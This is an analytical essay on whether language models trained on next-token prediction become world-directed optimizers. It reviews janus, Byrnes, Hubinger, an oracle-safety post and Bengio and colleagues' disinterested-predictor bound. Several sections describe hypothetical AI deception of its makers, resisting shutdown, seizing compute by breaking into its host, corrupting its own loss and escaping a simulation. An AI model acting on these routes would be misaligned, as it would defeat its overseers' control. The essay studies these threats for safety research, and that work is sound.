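Ordinary next-item training does not reward a network for making predictions that would make later items easier to predict. During training the network never reads its own output, because the next input is always the true next item from the record. janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, calls this kind of training consequence-blind, meaning that the training data are causally independent of what the model does. In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in which a network predicts z₁ from x, and then predicts z₂ from x and the true z₁. Even if z₁ = 0 always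 leads to z₂ = 0, while z₁ = 1 leads to a z₂ that is hard to predict, training does not push the network to predict z₁ = 0 more often.

For example, suppose z₁ is 0 or 1 equally often, and z₂ is always the same value after a 0 but any of eight values at random after a 1. An accurate network has an average loss of 1 bit on z₁ and 1.5 bits on z₂. If it raises its probability for z₁ = 0 to 90%, its loss on z₁ rises to about 1.74 bits. Its loss on z₂ stays at 1.5 bits, because training still supplies the true z₁. When the network later generates sequences from its own outputs, the same distortion would cut its average loss on z₂ to 0.3 bits, but the training loss does not include that reduction.

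This argument covers only the outputs. Training does push a transformer to prepare *activations* that later positions can use, because the gradient of a later token's loss flows back through the attention layers. In janus's example, a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" immediately looks up facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". A model with limited capacity can even predict the current token slightly less accurately in order to predict later ones better. In informal experiments, janus and colleagues blocked these gradients in models of 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. This reduced accuracy slightly in the smallest models and more in larger ones, though janus gives no figures. So a language model helps its later predictions through its activations, not by choosing text that is easy to predict.

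The argument also depends on how the training data was produced. Oesterheld notes that if training fed the network's own z₁ into the second prediction and let the gradient through, it would push the shared part of the network to shape the first output in ways that improve the second. janus adds that models increasingly train on text written by other models or their own predecessors, and that the effect is unclear. A unit test for consequence-blindness has a system play a prisoner's dilemma against its future self, where cooperating lowers the present reward and raises the next one. Some systems trained only on immediate reward fail the test, and supervised learning can also fail it when an outer loop tunes the learning process.

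### Objectives that are safe to pursue

In the thread about the word "mesa-optimizer", one commenter said that the label matters less than the function being optimized. Safety researchers worry about optimizers mainly because a system with almost any goal about the outside world can use money, computers and influence, and has a reason to avoid being switched off. That reasoning applies only if the system grades its outputs by their real-world results. An optimizer that grades them another way can be very powerful and still have no use for influence, and most functions don't depend on real-world results.

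The commenter's example is the function (x² − 2)², which is lowest at the square root of 2 and its negative. The search runs over values of x, so obtaining more computing power is not one of the options, even though it would yield more digits. The same holds for searches over slopes or matrices.

Others in the thread agreed that these networks are not consequentialists but thought the result still mattered. In the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, the researcher known as davidad calls it "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Before 2022, someone could dismiss the worry by saying that training would never find an internal optimization algorithm, because it is too inefficient or too unnatural for a network to contain. A network that does in-context regression by gradient descent makes that argument hard to maintain. But one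 reply conceded another reason for doubt, that training might favour inner optimizers that aim at accurate fits over ones that aim at results in the world.

I think both sides are right, though as the previous section noted, a single hard-wired update rule is a minimal sort of optimizer. The regression networks refute a claim about what networks can contain, but they provide almost no evidence about which objectives a more capable network would end up with.

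### Effects inside the algorithm and effects through the world

In 2021, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed classifying a program's processing steps by why they are there. Each step has some effects inside the algorithm, as when one number feeds into the next calculation, and others through the outside world, as when an output persuades a reader or an unusual pattern of memory access disturbs the hardware. The effects inside the algorithm would be the same if the program ran under encryption in a sealed bunker. Byrnes calls processing "within-universe" if a step is there only for its effects inside the algorithm, and "4th-wall-breaking" if it is there because of the effects it is expected to have through the outside world.

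Every step has some effect through the world, if only by warming the chip, but that effect usually doesn't help explain the step. Byrnes compares it to a butterfly whose wings cause a tornado months later, where the tornado doesn't help explain why butterflies flap their wings.

The argument about training then goes as follows.

1. Next-token training uses text that already exists. The right answer was fixed, often years earlier, before the model guessed.
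2. Nothing the model does through the world can therefore bring the answer closer to its guess.
3. Gradient descent strengthens a kind of processing if doing a little of it lowers the loss and doing more lowers the loss further. By step 2, processing aimed at the world gets no such help.
4. So training on past data should produce a model that does only within-universe processing.
5. A model of that sort won't manipulate people, take over computers or resist being switched off, except by freak accident.

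Byrnes is confident about step 5 and calls step 4 a low-confidence hunch.

On this view, a predictor is likely to contain an inner optimizer, which would be mostly harmless. A model might try several ways of processing its data and keep the one that scores best on some internal criterion. If that criterion is a poor proxy for accuracy, the model makes worse predictions on unfamiliar data, which Byrnes classes as a capability problem, not a safety problem. The next-item predictors misled by spurious pairs are an example.

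Step 2 has a loophole, because the loss is a number stored in a physical computer. Rapidly reading certain memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring ones (row-hammering), and a model whose computations happened to do this might corrupt its recorded loss. Byrnes replies that standard training computes the gradient symbolically, from the loss as the programmers wrote it. That gradient contains no term for flipped bits, so training is as likely to remove the row-hammering as to improve it. Training by trial and error, or by measuring the loss after small changes to the weights, would preserve it.

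Step 1 fails when people act on the predictions during training. In Byrnes's example, people secretly watch a model's share price forecasts and act on them. Their actions often turn a predicted fall into a rise, while predicted rises usually happen. The model is wrong more often when it predicts falls, so it gradually stops predicting them. Its forecasts become self-fulfilling without any planning by the model, because the data now depend on what it predicted.

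Byrnes also admits that the barrier between the two kinds of processing is imperfect. Some people believe they live in a computer simulation, and a few of them may try to influence whoever runs it. If they were right, they would be making the kind of jump described as unlikely in step 4. Similarly, a good predictor of people might model someone looking for a way out of a simulation, in enough detail for the modelled person to find one.

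### Whether a planner would be simpler

Evan Hubinger, the 2019 definition's lead author, objected to step 4, arguing that a model can pursue effects in the world even if training does not select for them. Hubinger expects deceptive models mainly because they may be simpler than the alternatives. Many networks fit the training data equally well, and gradient descent tends to find simple ones. If the simplest network that predicts well happens to have a goal in the world, and predicts well as a means to that goal, training could produce it without rewarding the goal.

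Byrnes accepted this reasoning for a different kind of system, like a robot that makes widgets. The robot has to substitute materials, negotiate with suppliers and repair itself, so any network that does the job must be able to plan in the real world. The simplest such network may be one that plans towards some very simple goal, such as turning its camera image white, and makes widgets because that serves the goal for the time being. Predicting does not require planning in the world, and Byrnes argued that a network without that ability would predict just as well and be simpler.

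Byrnes then anticipated the response that planning may not be a separate part that makes a network more complex, since it could arise from abilities that prediction does require, like modeling the world and searching over strategies. Hubinger agreed that this was the objection. So they disagree about whether a network that models the world and searches internally needs much extra machinery to start planning in the world.

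The results from small networks weakly support Byrnes's view. These networks tended to acquire only the machinery that lowered their loss. The next-item predictors and the TD transformer, for example, developed their procedures only when the hidden rule varied from one task to the next. If networks develop abilities only when the training data require them, they would learn to plan in the world only if the data required that too.

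The chess network is some evidence for the opposite view. Its training pushed it towards moves that a search program had found, and it learned to look ahead, although the training target did not require it to find the moves that way. Human text is full of the products of planning, from chess games to legal strategies, so a model that predicts text well may need something similar. Arbital notes that a system that imitates a human planner must represent planning somewhere inside itself. The chess result does not show whether a network would ever use such machinery for goals of its own, since the moves this network weighs are the ones it is trained to output.

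### Deciding what to compute

Another argument starts from the work of prediction itself. A forum post about oracles, systems that only answer questions, sets it out by proposing safe designs and then breaking them. A system that simply maximizes the accuracy of its camera predictions would do best by seizing the camera and feeding it a blank image forever. One can instead ask it to predict what would have happened if it had output nothing, but it could still affect the world by other routes, such as its hardware. So the designers give up on a perfect objective and train an ordinary network on fixed data, never acting on its outputs during training. The post argues that this is not safe either:

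1. Predicting hard things well takes general abilities, which training therefore strengthens.
2. A general predictor constantly makes decisions about its own computation, such as which inputs to attend to, which line of thought to continue, and when to stop and answer.
3. Training has shaped all these decisions to serve accurate prediction.
4. Once the system is capable enough, its options include getting more computing power by breaking into the machine it runs on, or giving answers that make later questions easier.
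5. The natural way for it to generalize is to use new options for the same purpose as the old ones.

The post's author doesn't claim that this is logically necessary, only that it should be the default assumption.

The second premise is plausible for hard questions. To predict how a mathematician will answer a problem after two weeks of work, a system probably has to split the problem into parts, as the mathematician does, and choosing bad parts would waste most of its effort. Recognizing an object in a picture doesn't require such decisions. Arbital raises the same concern that a useful AI might have to choose what to think about based on expected results.

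A critic in the comments replied that predictors don't arise this way. When engineers fit a model μ, they use data that came from the world while some earlier model m was in use:

L_m(μ) = average error of μ on data collected under m

The worry concerns a different quantity, L_μ(μ), which is a model's error on data that its own forecasts have shaped. Suppose that a forecast of p moves the average price of a share to 10 + p/2, except that a forecast of 0 closes the market and makes the price exactly 0. If the old model forecast 12, prices averaged 16, and refitting gives a model that forecasts 16. Prices then average 18, and 19 after the next refit, and the forecasts approach 20. A constant forecast of 0 would have no error, but refitting never moves towards it, because every step towards 0 increases the error on the data already collected.

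The post's author answered that the argument already assumed fixed training data. The concern is a model capable enough to work out, without practice, how its outputs would affect the world once people use it. During training it would predict like any other model, so its loss would look normal. While it was weak, it would know no better option than predicting, and once it understood its situation, it would deceive its makers.

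The critic then asked why training should produce that model in particular. A network that predicts well in training and afterwards crashes or displays a picture of a paperclip also has a perfect training loss. Pursuing influence is only one very specific thing a network could do outside training. Gradient descent also reaches capable networks through a series of partly capable ones. Before a network could reliably tell whether it was still in training, it would sometimes get this wrong and distort a prediction to influence the world. This would make its predictions less accurate, so the gradient would weaken the parts of the network responsible.

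The disagreement is over whether there is a stretch of training during which the planning is active but clumsy. None of the experiments on the networks above tested that, but they do show that the networks' decisions about computation have been modest. A transformer passes through a fixed number of layers, so it can't decide to think longer within one forward pass. MesaNet's solver could stop early once its solution was accurate enough, but engineers wrote the stopping rule, which compared numbers inside the layer. A language model that writes out its reasoning can decide what to work on next, though *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) used probes of the activations to show that its precise planning reaches only a short way ahead. Steps 1 to 3 of the argument are therefore likely to apply to current models to some extent. The cases here provide no direct evidence for or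 against step 5, which says what happens when the options come to include the outside world.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that prediction can be safe. The proposed system assigns probabilities to natural-language statements. Its target is the Bayesian posterior obtained by updating a broad prior over causal models of the world on a fixed dataset. "Disinterested" means that training gives the predictor no stake in the outcomes its answers cause.

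The proposal relies on two requirements. First, most training text must be presented as a record that somebody said something, such as "the author wrote that X", rather than as the bare claim X. A passage in which someone schemes or pleads for survival then becomes evidence about that person to be explained, rather than a pattern to continue. Second, training must contain no signal that rewards or selects a predictor because of what happens, or is predicted to happen, when people use its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on outcomes and, less obviously, choosing between saved versions of a model by how accurate they turned out to be after release.

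Accuracy alone would not be enough, as one of their examples shows. A number z goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the probability of going up is whatever the predictor announced, as long as that lies between ¼ and ¾. Since every forecast in that range is correct, a predictor could drive z toward 5 by announcing ¾ whenever z is below 5 and ¼ whenever it is above, and still be perfectly calibrated.

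To exclude such steering, Bengio and colleagues require the training process to treat futures symmetrically. If relabelling future outcomes changes neither their prior probabilities nor anything about the past, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart the same way. They prove that such relabelling does not affect the Bayesian posterior. In the example, the relabelling swaps up and down. A predictor that respects the symmetry must pull at z exactly as hard as it pulls the other way at −z, so it cannot steer to 5 from both sides. Bengio and colleagues note that it could still steer to 0, which the swap leaves unchanged.

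Even with a safe target, training might pass through dangerous predictors on the way, since the target is never reached exactly. The main theorem deals with this case. Call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than an allowed amount, even with a guardrail that withholds answers the predictor itself rates as risky. Group all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are still random, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that share within a band. Then at every step of training

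probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

If at most one in a million predictors is dangerous in each band, and training raises that share at most a hundredfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in ten thousand. This bound holds in each band, so it also holds for the overall probability, which is an average over the bands.

The argument therefore depends on whether C and R are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000. For C, they argue that without a training signal about consequences, training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident.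 They apply the same reasoning to inner optimizers, which would have to produce the same rare pattern of errors to do harm.

The figure for R is much too optimistic for neural networks, and Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. A network's errors come from shared weights, so they can be correlated. The one-layer regression network overshoots on *every* prompt with large inputs because it uses a single step size for all its answers. An inner optimizer with a goal in the world could likewise produce 10,000 coordinated errors from one compact mechanism. How rare such a mechanism is among random networks, and how readily training finds it, depends on how simple it is. This is relevant to the disagreement between Hubinger and Byrnes.

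Bengio and colleagues state other limits. Neither C nor R can be computed in practice. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is large but never that it is small. The guarantee leaves out misuse and harm from honest mistakes, and it assumes that the ideal posterior, with its guardrail, would be safe. The paper specifies what the data processing must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it and reports no trained system. The design doesn't start from a pretrained language model, so the result does not carry over to current chatbots, which are trained to continue human text directly and then trained further with reinforcement learning.

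The regression and next-item networks meet the central requirement because a random generator produced their data without using their outputs. The chess and Sokoban networks, which also provided the evidence of choosing outputs for their effects, do not meet it because their training used the results of their own play.

### A model of the world without a preference

Much of the disagreement over predictors conflates knowing about the world with having an objective about it. For example, a weather service can have an excellent model of the atmosphere without wanting it to rain.

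Next-token training produces models of the process that generates the data. Shai (2024), in *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety*, reports that transformers represent belief states, which are probability distributions over the hidden states of that process. Linear readouts recover the belief states from the activations, even when the set of possible beliefs forms a fractal. The belief states also carry information about the entire future of the sequence, beyond the next token.

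A belief state does not include preferences. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, a fair one and one that lands heads 90% of the time, and tosses it repeatedly. After two heads, the probability that it is the biased coin is 76%, and the probability of heads on the next toss is about 81%. A predictor uses the 76% to calculate the 81% and needs no preferences to do so. A gambler with the same belief also needs a list of possible bets and a preference for money. Someone paid to lose could hold the same belief and bet on tails. The belief is the same in all three cases, so finding a belief state in a network is no evidence that it prefers one coin to the other.

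The next-item predictors grouped past observations into bundles. These bundles are a comparable model of a hidden state, and the predictors used them only to improve their forecasts.

A predictor without preferences can still output text directed at a goal. janus separates the model from the characters it simulates. If a consequence-blind model continues a story about a power-seeking politician, the simulated politician seeks their own power, not the model's. This is somewhat reassuring about what the model would do to its own training or its successors, but less so if someone connects the output to a bank account, because a simulated schemer's instructions can move real money.

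For a regression network's internal objective to become a goal about the world, the network would also have to model the process behind its data, predict what would follow from each of its possible outputs, rank those predictions, and output whatever ranks highest. The regression and sequence cases support only the first of these. The chess network does the rest within a board game, at least on the hard tactical positions where researchers tested it, and the Sokoban agent plans routes and then follows them. Both learned this from training that depended on the outcomes of games or levels. No case shows a network trained only to predict existing data going beyond fitting its input to choose outputs for their effects.

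Algorithm Distillation comes closest to an inner objective about the outside world. Its transformer learned only to predict recorded actions, and the records were complete before training began, so Byrnes's first three steps apply to it. Yet its reward rises when it acts on its own predictions. Training did not reward it for changing the world, but the records came from an algorithm that was learning to do so, and the transformer learned enough of the pattern to do the same. If it is only imitating, it has no goal of its own, even though its actions bring about more and more reward.
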